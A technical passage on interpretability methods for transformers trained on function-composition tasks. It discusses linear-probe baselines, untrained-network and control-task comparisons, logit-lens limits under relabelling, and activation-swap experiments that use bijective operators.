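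The operator is also available to the probe. The residual stream at the position of F begins with F's own vector, and attention can add a copy of x to it. A linear probe can then give each label one score based on x and another based on the operator, and add the two. The following table shows the best possible accuracy for the intermediate result when every pair of starting token and operator is equally common:

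| What the probe can use | F and R | F and H | Eight operators that add 0 to 7 modulo 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| The operator | 12.5% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| The starting token | 56.3% | 68.8% | 12.5% |
| Separate codes of both, with a linear probe | 93.8% | 100% | at least 75% |

The 100% for F and H means that varying the operator doesn't always remove the false positive. For each x, suppose the probe gives 10.5 points to h(x), and 10 points to f(x) if it is a different token. If the operator is F, the probe adds 1 point to each of 3, 5, 6 and 7, and 2 points to 4. If the operator is H, it adds nothing. On "7 F", the correct answer 4 gets 12 points and 3 gets 11.5. On "7 H", the correct answer 3 gets 10.5 points and 4 gets 10. The same rule gives the right answer for all 16 pairs, although the network has only placed the codes for x and the operator side by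 side.

### What a linear probe can't do with separate codes

A perfect score of this kind is impossible if the library's operation table is a Latin square. The table has one row per starting token and one column per operator, and it is a Latin square if every token appears exactly once in each row and each column. A column meets this condition when its operator is a bijection. A row meets it when the operators map its starting token to each of the N tokens exactly once. The operation is then invertible in each argument, so the result together with either the starting token or the operator determines the other. Addition modulo 8 is an example.

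The proof below is an original derivation, not a published result. For starting token x and operator o, a linear probe on separate one-hot codes gives label y the score

$$s_y(x,o) = A_{y,x} + B_{y,o} + c_y$$

Let t(x,o) be the correct label. Adding up the scores of the correct labels over all N² pairs gives

$$\sum_{x,o} s_{t(x,o)}(x,o) = \sum_{x,y} A_{y,x} + \sum_{o,y} B_{y,o} + N\sum_y c_y$$

This holds because t(x,o) takes each value once as o varies with x fixed, and once as x varies with o fixed. A fixed permutation that moves every token, such as adding 1 modulo N, turns each correct label into a wrong one. The wrong labels also take each value once as either input varies with the other fixed, so their scores have the same total as those of the correct labels. But a perfect probe would score the correct label above the wrong one for every pair, which would make the correct labels'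 total larger, so no perfect probe can exist.

The same reasoning works for just two different bijections. Take F and R, and let $d_y = B_{y,F} - B_{y,R}$ be the advantage that operator F gives to label y. To answer correctly under both operators, the probe needs $d_{f(x)} > d_{r(x)}$ for every x where f(x) and r(x) differ. This is impossible, because f(x) and r(x) each run through the whole alphabet, so both sides have the same total when summed over all x. With F and the many-to-one function H, the right-hand side counts some tokens several times and others not at all, so the argument gives no contradiction.

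The result rules out only a perfect score. With F and R, a linear probe can get 15 of the 16 pairs right. With the eight addition operators, it can get 48 of the 64 pairs right, or 75%, by placing the labels 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 at positions 4 to 11 on a line and choosing the label nearest to the ordinary sum of the starting token and the number added. A researcher can find the baseline for a given library by training the same type of probe directly on one-hot codes of x and the operator, with the same training and test pairs.

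*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of target matters. One of its tasks asks for the nesting depth in a string of brackets, which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Depth is therefore a linear function of the token counts, and in a transformer it is fully readable from the first layer. Another task asks for the running product of permutations of three objects, and this result becomes more readable from layer to layer.

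### Comparing with an untrained network

If a probe beats the baseline for separate codes, the site holds some mixture of x and the operator. But an untrained network also mixes its inputs, because its attention weights depend on several tokens at once and its MLP layers are nonlinear. If there are 64 pairs and each activation has 256 entries, random mixing can make all 64 activations linearly independent. A linear probe can then fit any table on the pairs it was trained on.

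In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a small untrained network. Once this network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. They therefore recommend also running a reverse test, which measures how much of the variation in the activations the target values explain. At a width of 1,024, the target values explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. In a composition task, this test also needs several operators, because x and f(x) explain the same variation when f is a single bijection.

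A simple precaution is to run the same probes on untrained networks with the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this for BERT. Probes for film-review sentiment beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer could a statistical test distinguish the trained network from 100 randomly initialized copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The paper suggests, as a useful contrast, a target that can't be decoded linearly from the input tokens. A composition task with two or more bijections provides such a target, at least when the tokens have separate codes.

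The number of random copies, B, limits how small the p-value can be. The p-value is the number of copies that do at least as well as the trained network, plus 1, divided by B + 1. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used the same control on a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Without that comparison, the first score could have been mistaken for evidence that the network had learned chemistry.

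*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared trained networks by probing them for the intermediate values of a composed modular function. Probes could read these values better when the network had received a curriculum of the separate steps. But the curriculum also put examples of these steps into the input sequence, which may explain part of the difference.

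### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang use a control task to test the probe itself. The task gives each word type a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to learn them by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe for parts of speech in ELMo, a recurrent language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Real-task accuracy alone would not reveal that the second probe could memorize far more. Smaller hidden layers and weight penalties could improve selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not consistently improve it.

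Hewitt and Liang also found that the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe can rely on them more. Similarly, a probe on an early layer of a composition network may score highly for f(x) because x is especially easy to read there.

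In a composition task with a single function, the real task resembles a control task because an arbitrary shuffle f gives each starting token a fixed, meaningless label, as Hewitt and Liang's random labels do. If x is fully readable, the probe will score 100% on both tasks, and its selectivity will be zero. For a bijection, this holds even if the network keeps only f(x), because f(x) identifies x. With the many-to-one h, keeping only h(x) would make the control labels harder to predict, so selectivity could rise.

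With several operators, a researcher can build a control by drawing a new random bijection for each operator and training a second probe to predict the resulting values from the same activations. If the control probe does as well as the real probe on pairs seen in training, the activations may only identify each pair. On withheld pairs, the real probe should do better if the network represents the intermediate result 1 the same way after "4 F" and "0 R". If it does no better, that failure is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the same value differently after each operator.

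A control has to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state would restore the correct answer. States from earlier in the chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control therefore gave every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. In a composition task, the corresponding control would shuffle the values of f(x) among prompts with the same starting token. If the task uses only one function, those prompts all have the same f(x), so the shuffle changes nothing.

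Control accuracy also depends on the representation, though, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any contribution from the representation. The same doubt applies to the invented tables, since a probe can learn them only if the activations distinguish the pairs.

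### Information and how easily a probe can read it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole attempt to separate what a representation contains from what a probe learns. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a target T and a representation R:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the target, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Processing a sentence can never add information about T. If a network maps every sentence to different activations, that mapping is invertible, so the activations contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence.

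In a composition task where f(x) is uniformly distributed over eight tokens, the prompt contains all 3 bits of information about f(x), and so does any site that represents x and the operator separately. Measuring those 3 bits therefore can't show whether the network computed f(x). If f is a fixed bijection, every site of every network, trained or not, contains as much information about x as about f(x).

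A probe used to find intermediate results should be simple, because the Latin-square argument depends on the probe being unable to learn the tables for F, R and G and apply them to x by itself. A probe with hidden layers can do this. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information, but this is poor advice for finding intermediate results.

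They also acknowledge that probing can be used to find out whether a network makes information easier to extract, though they consider this hard to define. In a composition task, a workable version of the question is whether a linear probe can predict f(x) better from the activations than from separate codes of x and the operator. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring what a representation adds beyond a baseline for a specified family of probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded with it, and argues that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

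Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show why the baseline matters. BERT's activations gave at most 12% more information about grammatical relations between words than did fastText, which assigns each word the same vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages.

Even a probe that beats every baseline doesn't show which part of the activation the network uses. Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he tested, so the value was also readable elsewhere in the activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for a language model into smaller features. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered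 only to the probe.

How a researcher fits the probe can make this mismatch worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that regression probes without a penalty on large weights could decode the target along directions the network did not use, even in a toy transformer where the probe had seen every possible input. It recommends choosing the penalty's strength by how well interventions along the probe's direction work rather than by how accurately the probe decodes.

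## Decoding the intermediate result with the logit lens

The logit lens requires no extra training, so it can't learn the table for f from labels as a trained probe can. But it can miss f(x) if the network stores the value in a form that the output layer doesn't decode.

### Why a shared alphabet matters

The intermediate result in "4 F G" is 1, which is also a possible final answer, for example to "0 F G". Training has therefore given the output layer a direction for 1, and an activation that points in that direction gets its highest score for 1.

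The logit lens can decode an intermediate result even when the functions aren't invertible. The many-to-one function h also sends 4 to 1, and the same row of the output layer can decode that 1. Invertibility is not enough if the intermediate results and final answers use different symbols. Suppose F maps the eight digits one to one to eight colours, and G maps the colours one to one back to digits. If every training prompt applies F and then G, no colour is ever a correct answer. Training then never rewards the output layer for telling red from blue, so there is no reason to expect the lens to show the right colour, although a probe could still learn to identify all eight.

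The lens can also work on large language models when the intermediate result is an ordinary output token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 (9B) sixteen examples of sums that were off by one, such as 1+1=3, and then a new sum. For 3+3, the model should answer 7, and the ordinary sum 6 is the intermediate result. At each layer, the paper compared the scores of 6 and 7 on these prompts with their scores on prompts containing normal sums. The curves for the two kinds of prompt separated clearly only after layer 25, and the gap between the scores of 6 and 7 fell sharply after layer 38. This supports the paper's account that the model first adds normally and then applies the extra 1 in late layers.

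*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures the reciprocal rank of f(x), which is 1 if f(x) has the highest score, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. It takes the highest value across layers as a sign that f(x) is present. A high rank is unlikely to be luck in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but with an alphabet of eight, a site with no information still puts the right token first on one prompt in eight. Among 12 independent sites like this, at least one would put the right token first on about 80% of prompts. The real figure is lower because layers of the same network are not independent, but it is still safer to choose the site on one set of prompts and measure accuracy on another.

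### Relabelling

Final answers alone don't determine how a network stores the intermediate result. For any permutation p of the alphabet,

$$g\circ f = (g\circ p^{-1})\circ(p\circ f)$$

A network can therefore relabel the intermediate result by storing p(f(x)) instead of f(x) and undoing p when it applies g. This doesn't change its answer to any prompt.

For example, let p be r, which adds 1 modulo 8:

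| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True intermediate result f(x) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Stored token r(f(x)) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Answer g(f(x)) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

If the network stores these tokens in the output code, the lens never shows f(x), because r maps every token to a different one. A probe can still predict f(x) perfectly by learning that a stored 2 means 1, a stored 3 means 2, and so on. On "4 F G" the lens shows 2, which is also the final answer, so a researcher who looked only at this prompt might think the network had skipped the intermediate result. On the other seven prompts, the stored token differs from the answer.

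With eight tokens, there are 40,320 choices of p, and only one leaves every token unchanged. A random permutation leaves one token in place on average, so the average lens accuracy over all these codes is 12.5%. Guessing gives the same accuracy, so relabelling can look just like missing information. These codes all reuse the eight output directions, but a network whose activations have 256 entries can also represent the eight values by vectors unrelated to the output layer.

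Longer chains allow a different code at each step. With a second permutation q,

$$r\circ g\circ f = (r\circ q^{-1})\circ(q\circ g\circ p^{-1})\circ(p\circ f)$$

Bijections prevent the network from merging intermediate results, but not from relabelling them. If g comes last, the network needs eight different codes for the eight intermediate results, but it can assign those codes to the tokens in any way. Many-to-one functions also allow relabelling, since the same identity holds with h in place of f or g. If h comes last, the network can also merge intermediate results.

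Bijections give the lens one advantage over a probe. When the operators are fixed, you can't use probe accuracy to distinguish the starting token, the intermediate result and the answer, but you can use the lens, because its labels are fixed. For example, if the lens output is 1 at an inner site and 2 at the final output on "4 F G", and the corresponding tokens on the other seven prompts, this distinguishes f(x) from both x and the answer.

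### How short chains favour the output code

Suppose the training data contains "4 F" with the answer 1 and "4 F G" with the answer 2. The activations at F are the same in both prompts because F comes before G. To answer "4 F", the network has to turn the activation at F into the output code for 1 by the last layer. If it already uses that code in earlier layers, including for "4 F G", it doesn't have to convert the result from a different code later.

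In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) use this shared beginning to explain why training on single facts speeds up two-step learning. They trained an eight-layer transformer to follow two relations in a row among 2,000 entities and output only the final entity. The relations map to randomly chosen entities, so they are not bijections. They argue that training on single facts confines the activation at the first relation to a region from which the output layer can read the intermediate entity.

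Ye and colleagues then removed from training every one-step fact that also served as a step in a training chain, but kept a separate set of one-step facts with the same target entities. At first, the network answered some of the removed facts correctly, so the output layer could decode the entity reached by the first relation. This ability later declined, while accuracy on new two-step queries kept rising. They conclude that the network replaced its original representation of the entity with one that the output layer can't decode.

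This is the most direct evidence for relabelling in a trained network, although it concerns the network's final output at that position, and the lens might have shown something different a few layers earlier. The experiment also shows that it isn't enough for tokens to appear as answers somewhere in the training data. When Ye and colleagues removed only some of the single facts, the network answered the missing ones correctly, which they attribute to the remaining facts about the same intermediate entities. A researcher who plans to use the lens should therefore include single-step prompts for every operator in the library.

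Such prompts also guarantee some lens successes that reveal little. If the network answers "4 F" correctly at the position of F, the lens must show 1 there after the last layer, even when the full prompt is "4 F G". But no later position can use that activation, because attention in each layer reads from the layer before. Only a success in an earlier layer can have anything to do with the answer to "4 F G". (If every prompt ends with a marker such as "=", the network gives its answer at the marker, and single-step prompts have less influence on the code at F.)

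Training on single facts can make a value decodable even in a middle layer before the network can use that value in a chain. Ye and colleagues applied the logit lens after layer 5 and found the correct intermediate entity in 92.1% of cases when the network could not yet answer new two-step queries. This rose to 98.8% once the network could answer them, and to 99.9% at the end of training.

### Different codes for the same token

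Training on single-step prompts for every function does not guarantee that a model uses a single code for each token. In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) divided 32 bijections on eight symbols into two groups. In one version of the task, each training chain used functions from only one group, while test chains alternated between groups. The training data also included every function applied on its own to every symbol.

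A transformer that reuses the same layer weights scored 100% on new chains of the kind it was trained on, but averaged only 75% on the alternating chains, with 20% of its 25 runs exceeding 95%. The neural data router, a modified transformer, also averaged 75%. When training chains alternated and test chains stayed within one group, the two models averaged 21% and 34%, and no run exceeded 95%.

Csordás and colleagues then compared the activations just below the output layer when different functions produced the same symbol. Because a bijection produces every symbol, the comparison for each symbol covered all 32 functions. A function like h, which never outputs 6, would have been missing from the comparison for that symbol. In one failed run of the neural data router, the activations for 6 formed two clusters, one for each group of functions, while those for 3 split only partially. In successful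 runs, each symbol had the same code across all functions.

In the failed run, the network answered single-function prompts correctly, so the output layer must have mapped both clusters to 6. The lens would therefore decode both as the same token. But functions in one group had never received the other group's code for 6 during training, so a correctly decoded value can still be unusable for the next step.

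A third version of the task left out single-function prompts. Each pair of steps followed one of two paths, and the test combined the first step of one path with the second step of the other. If the two paths have no functions in common, training does not require the network to use the same code on both. The neural data router was fully accurate only when the paths shared 16 of the 32 functions and about six of the eight symbols reached each shared function from both paths.

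A token can also have different codes as an input and as an output. The network represents an input token by its embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, while the lens uses the rows of the output layer. Lin, Chen and Xu point out in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) that standard training on separate facts doesn't require the network to treat the two codes as equivalent. They add examples in which the correct answer is the input token itself, which they call an identity bridge. In the simplified theoretical model of *Feature Resemblance* (2026), the two codes stay nearly orthogonal without such examples, and two-step reasoning fails even though the model learns both single steps.

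Identity examples are not a general solution. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the examples' success to a direct association between the starting entity and the answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network used the intermediate entity. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) tried these examples in a harder setting, with 200 entities, 20 relations and no two-step training, and found no composition.

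Venuto and Venuto succeeded with a different change to the training data. They kept the two-step examples and repeated each single fact with a placeholder in front, which put its relation in the position of the second relation in a two-step query. The network then learned to combine facts it had never seen in a chain. This worked only when the facts used in training chains also appeared in the new format. They did not test the lens, but their result suggests that a network doesn't automatically treat a token from the prompt and the same token computed internally as one value. If the lens fails at F, comparing the activation with the embeddings of the eight tokens is therefore also worthwhile.

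### Steps written out and direct answers

An early study of bijections, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, shows that where the intermediate results appear matters a lot. Its main network had 12 layers and was trained on 100,000 sequences. Each prompt had six data tokens and five slots for the operators applied to them, which allowed 3,125 compositions.

When the training sequences included each intermediate result, training on 30 to 100 compositions was enough for the network to answer almost perfectly on all 3,125. Training only on single functions, with the identity in the other slots, was not enough. When the network had to output the final answer directly, it failed to generalize even after training on 2,000 compositions.

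Shorter chains didn't help in the direct format. With two slots and 25 bijections to choose from in each, the network trained on 500 of the 625 compositions and still failed on the remaining 125. The paper attributes this to the network having to carry out all steps in one pass through its layers. Computing g(f(x)) requires the table for g in a later layer than the table for f, and computing f(g(x)) requires the reverse, so the network may need copies of each table in several layers. The paper proves that a suitable network with one layer per function exists, but training did not produce such a network.

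The functions were bijections in both formats, so invertibility alone did not make the network learn reusable steps.

To see where the network computes each step, the paper used the network's output layer as a probe, a method also called the logit lens. It decoded the activations after every attention and MLP layer, using 1,000 inputs and 200 compositions. Accuracy jumped after MLP layers near the end of the network and rarely rose after attention layers. One caption in the appendix attributes the jumps to attention layers, which is inconsistent with the text and the other results. In a one-layer network, attention focused on the current operator and the token it applied to, and the whole increase in accuracy came after the MLP layer. This suggests that attention selects the function and its input, and the MLP layer looks up the result.

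These measurements come from networks that wrote out every step, so the decoded value was the next output token, not a hidden intermediate result. In this layout, a network completes "F G 4" with 1 and then 2. Its training target is 1 at the position of 4 and 2 at the position of the written 1, so a lens that shows 1 at the position of 4 is tracking the network's next output. The measurements therefore show how deep in the network a single step takes place, but not whether a network that answers "F G 4" with 2 alone computes 1 as an intermediate result.

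The direct format did work for one combination of functions, in which one slot held one of 25 bijections on the token values and the other held one of 25 rearrangements of the six positions. A network with at least two or three layers generalized to all 625 compositions after training on 250 of them. A speculative explanation in the paper is that one function changes the token values and the other changes their positions.

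Another likely reason is that these functions commute, so their order makes no difference. Take the string 4 1 7. Applying f to each token gives 1 5 4, and swapping the first two tokens then gives 5 1 4. Doing the swap first gives 1 4 7, and applying f then gives 5 1 4 again. At each output position, the network only has to find the right input token and look it up once, so it doesn't need to apply one lookup table to the output of another. Commuting also makes the lens results harder to interpret, because both 1 5 4 and 1 4 7 are possible intermediate results. All the functions were invertible both in this experiment and in the ones that failed, so invertibility can't explain the difference.

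### Reading a negative result

If the lens doesn't show f(x), the network may not compute it, or may store it in a different encoding or location. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) describes good lens performance as more informative than high probe accuracy, but notes that poor lens performance doesn't mean the answer is missing from a layer.

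*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that when a language model had to count items, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.997, while the logit lens on the same activations was correct at most 23.4% of the time. These scores are not fully comparable, because R² can be high when predictions are close but not exact, whereas the lens is counted as correct only when it gives the exact token. The activations were also averaged over several positions. At the last position, where the model gives its answer, the lens reached 41.6%. The count probe's directions were no better aligned with the output layer than chance, while those of a probe for the model's predicted next token were 3.3 times as well aligned.

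The first step after a negative lens result is therefore to train a probe at the same sites, with the baselines and untrained networks that any probe needs. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a probe on Gemma-2 (9B) typically identified the correct option in earlier layers than the lens did. If a probe beats its controls where the lens fails, relabelling is a plausible explanation. If both fail and the remaining map is a bijection, merging can't explain the failures. The network may hold the value at another site or in a code that a linear probe can't read, or it may reach the answer without computing f(x).

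A table of the lens's errors can reveal the simplest kind of relabelling. For each true intermediate result, the researcher records which token the lens shows most often. Under the code in the worked example, a true 1 would appear as 2 whether the prompt began with "4 F" or "0 R". If the site only held the starting token in the output code, the lens would show 4 for "4 F" and 0 for "0 R". The check needs at least two operators, because with F alone, the starting token is itself a relabelling of f(x).

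The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Barez and colleagues explain that this correction is a linear map plus a constant shift, trained to match the network's final output. It can help when a layer stores information in a different form, but it can also make intermediate results harder to find. If every prompt ends in G, a single linear map can turn the code for 1 into the code for 2, so the tuned lens may show the answer at a site that holds only f(x). Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more often than the ordinary logit lens.

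*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a more restricted correction, which can only rescale and shift each entry of the activation separately. This limits what the correction can learn by itself, but it also means the correction generally can't undo a relabelling, which may require mixing several entries.

The Jacobian lens, another recent variant, estimates how an inner activation influences the network's outputs at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. Barez and colleagues describe it as useful for tasks with several reasoning steps, but mainly in the middle layers. In the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, these layers lie between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. The lens might miss the intermediate result in a composition network trained only on final answers. If the site holds 1, the final answer is 2 after G or R and 0 after H, so the lens could point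 to 2 and 0 instead of 1.

A researcher can also train a second network on the same function library with single-step prompts added. If the logit lens decodes f(x) in this network, neither the functions nor the network's size explains why the lens failed on the first. But the added prompts may have changed how the network solves the task, so the result doesn't show that the first network also computed f(x) in a form the lens couldn't decode.

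## Swapping intermediate results between runs

A probe or a logit lens can find a value that the network never uses. Replacing that value with one from another run tests whether the network uses it, but only if the new value should change the answer. Bijections help most here because they guarantee that different intermediate values give different answers.

### Silent swaps

Suppose the recipient's intermediate result is v, the donor's is w, and the remaining map is m. If the site holds the intermediate result and the later layers use it, the swap should change the answer from m(v) to m(w). When m is injective, these answers differ whenever v and w differ. The new answer also identifies the intermediate result that produced it, because m sends only one token to each answer. On "4 F G", the seven other possible intermediate results lead to seven other answers.

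With H in place of G, many swaps are silent, meaning they can't change the correct answer. Because h merges 0, 1, 2 and 3, replacing a 1 with a 3 makes no difference even in a network that uses the intermediate result perfectly. Of the 8 × 7 = 56 ordered swaps between different tokens, 12 stay within the group 0 to 3 and two exchange 4 and 5, which h also merges, so 14 swaps, or 25%, are silent.

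For any function on n tokens that sends $c_y$ tokens to output y,

$$\text{silent share} = \frac{\sum_y c_y(c_y-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The fraction of silent swaps is zero exactly when the function is a bijection. Otherwise, it depends on how many tokens share each output, not just on the number of different outputs. Halving and rounding down has four different outputs, as h does, but it merges tokens only in pairs, so 8 of its 56 swaps (14%) are silent.

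Silent swaps become more common with every many-to-one step that remains. If the network still has to apply k random functions, drawn independently, two different tokens survive each step as different tokens with probability 1 − 1/n. The expected silent share is therefore

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

| Tokens in the alphabet | 1 function left | 5 functions left | 10 functions left |
|---|---|---|---|
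| 8 | 12.5% | 49% | 74% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The formula doesn't cover repeated use of the same function, which can be worse. Applying h twice sends every token to 0, so none of the 56 swaps changes the output.

Silent swaps, where the predicted answer is the same as the old one, can make the usual scores too high or too low. If the score is the share of answers that match the prediction, a site with no influence still matches on every silent swap, so it gets 25% under H. It gets 41% when five random functions on ten tokens remain to be applied. If the score is the share of answers that change, a site that carries the intermediate result perfectly gets only 75% under H.

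Leaving out the silent cases, as Liang and colleagues do, corrects both scores but leaves some distinctions untested. The 42 remaining swaps under H include none between 1 and 3, or between 4 and 5. If every prompt ends in H, a network that stores only which of the groups {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} and {7} the intermediate result belongs to would still pass all 42.

A library can include functions that aren't bijections and still avoid this problem. The activation at F doesn't depend on the operator that follows, so a researcher can run the swaps on prompts that end in G. The function that produced the intermediate result can also be many-to-one, as in "4 H G", because only the map applied afterward matters.

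### A donor with a different operator

Even when the remaining map is injective, a badly chosen donor can make the result ambiguous. If the site holds f(x), swapping its contents from "5 F G" into "4 F G" should change the answer from 2 to 5. But the answer would also be 5 if the site held only the donor's starting token, because the recipient's own F would turn that 5 into 6, and G would turn 6 into 5. When donor and recipient share their first operator, this kind of swap can't distinguish a site that holds f(x) from one that holds x.

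The remedy is a donor with a different first operator. In "2 R G", r sends 2 to 3, and g sends 3 to 1. Swapping the activation at the position of R into "4 F G" at the position of F can have four simple outcomes:

| What the later layers take from the donor | Value that enters the last function | Answer with G last | Answer with H last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | f(4) = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The intermediate result 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
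| The starting token 2 | f(2) = 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The operator R | r(4) = 5 | 3 | 1 |

Each of the four cases gives a different answer when G is applied last, but when H is last, three of them give 0, including the one in which the swap did nothing.

Some donors are less useful even with G last. The donor "5 R G" can't distinguish the starting token from the intermediate result, because f and r both send 5 to 6. Of the eight starting tokens a donor can pair with R, only 2, 3, 6 and 7 distinguish all four cases for the recipient "4 F G". If H is last, none of them do.

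In a network that works step by step, the answer should change with the layer at which the researcher makes the swap. Before the first layer, the position of F holds only the operator, so the swap turns the prompt into "4 R G" and the answer is 3. Once attention has brought information about the starting token to F, the answer should be 1. After the position of G has received the information it needs from F, a swap at F no longer changes the answer, which stays at 2. Swapping at the starting token before the first layer should give 6, which helps check that the code works.

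Even if the answer is 1, the site may hold either the 3 or the 2 and the R separately, for a later layer to combine. Swapping the whole activation moves both the 2 and the R, so this test can't distinguish the two cases, which is the same weakness as a probe on separate codes.

One way to test whether the activations after "2 R", "0 F" and "5 G", which all lead to 3, share a code for 3 or hold uncombined tokens and operators is to average them and transplant the average. A shared code should survive the averaging. If the tokens and operators are uncombined, the average contains three of each but no information about which token goes with which operator. Of the nine possible pairings, three give 3 and three give 6, so the answer for 3 should have no advantage over the answer for 6. A failure to produce the answer for 3 would be harder to interpret than a success, since the average may not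 resemble any activation that the network normally produces.

### Swaps that should change nothing

A second kind of donor reaches the same intermediate result from a different starting token and operator. In "0 R G", r sends 0 to 1, which is also f(4). Swapping this donor into "4 F G" should leave the answer at 2 if the site carries the intermediate result. If the site carries the starting token, the recipient's F gives f(0) = 3 and the answer becomes 1. If it carries the operator, the answer becomes 3.

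An unchanged answer means little on its own, because the answer also stays the same if the network ignores the site. It is good evidence that the network uses the intermediate result, and not the route that led to it, when a swap between different values also succeeds. This evidence also depends on the remaining map. With H last, swapping in the starting token 0 gives h(3) = 0, which is the recipient's old answer, so the answer would stay the same for the wrong reason.

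In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a looped transformer that follows chains of relations between entities. They found the part of the activation from which a probe reads the current entity and replaced only that part, at one position. Replacements from donor runs with a different entity redirected the later entities and the final answer. When the donor run had reached the same entity through different relations, the original answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of the tested cases. As a further control, they replaced random parts of the activation.

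The swap replaces only the entity part of the activation because a whole activation also contains traces of the starting token, the operators and the progress of the computation. Any of these can disturb the recipient's run even when the intermediate result is the same.

### Permutations on a knowledge graph

Liang and colleagues ran a detailed set of swaps on their knowledge-graph task, in which each relation leads from one entity to the next. Every relation is a random permutation of the entities, so the composition of the remaining relations is injective at every point of the path. The training paths had at most 11 relations.

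The two networks, MR-Loop and DR-Loop, use their loops differently. MR-Loop adds the original input embeddings to its activations on every pass. It makes one pass for each input token and gives its answer at a marker after the last relation. DR-Loop receives the embeddings only at the start. It was trained with a random number of passes, between two and eight, and gives its answer at an empty padding position at the end. The networks differ in other details too, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the number of passes alone.

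The logit lens showed that MR-Loop and DR-Loop also keep the intermediate entity in different places. MR-Loop keeps it at the end marker. On paths of 14 relations, the lens ranked the correct next entity first at the marker on every evaluated pass, while its accuracy at the relation tokens was close to zero. In DR-Loop, the entity after relation k appears at the position of relation k. At their best pass, the first 11 entities had average probabilities of about 0.95 to 1.00, and the 12th and 13th, which lie beyond the training length, had about 0.90 to 0.92.

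For MR-Loop, the donor was a different path on the same graph. Liang and colleagues replaced the recipient's activation at the end marker with the donor's and kept the recipient's relations. If the marker holds the current entity, the network should apply the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. On paths of 19 relations, it did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the 11th and 95.2% at the 14th. It never gave the recipient's next entity in these cases.

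They also changed which relation MR-Loop applied by replacing a relation token's activation with the same token's activation from another pass. When they gave the next relation's token its activation from a later pass, the network skipped that relation and applied the one after it in 54 of 58 cases beyond the training length. When they gave the previous relation's token its activation from an earlier pass, the network applied that relation again in 54 of 59 cases.

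The totals are below the original 64 paths because some of these swaps left the result unchanged. Bijections don't prevent this when the swap changes the operator, since two relations can map an entity to the same output, and the same relation can occur twice in a row. Only a library whose operation table is a Latin square, such as addition modulo 8, guarantees that swapping two different operators changes the result.

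For DR-Loop, Liang and colleagues used 64 prompts with 14 relations each. Each donor prompt had the same relations as its recipient but a different starting entity. Liang and colleagues say their predictions are unambiguous because the relations are permutations, so the two paths never meet. If each relation were instead an independent random function on 100 entities, as many as their graphs contain, about 9% of swaps at position 5 would not change the expected final answer, because the two paths would merge during the nine remaining relations.

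They replaced the activation at one position before the first layer and kept replacing it on all later passes:

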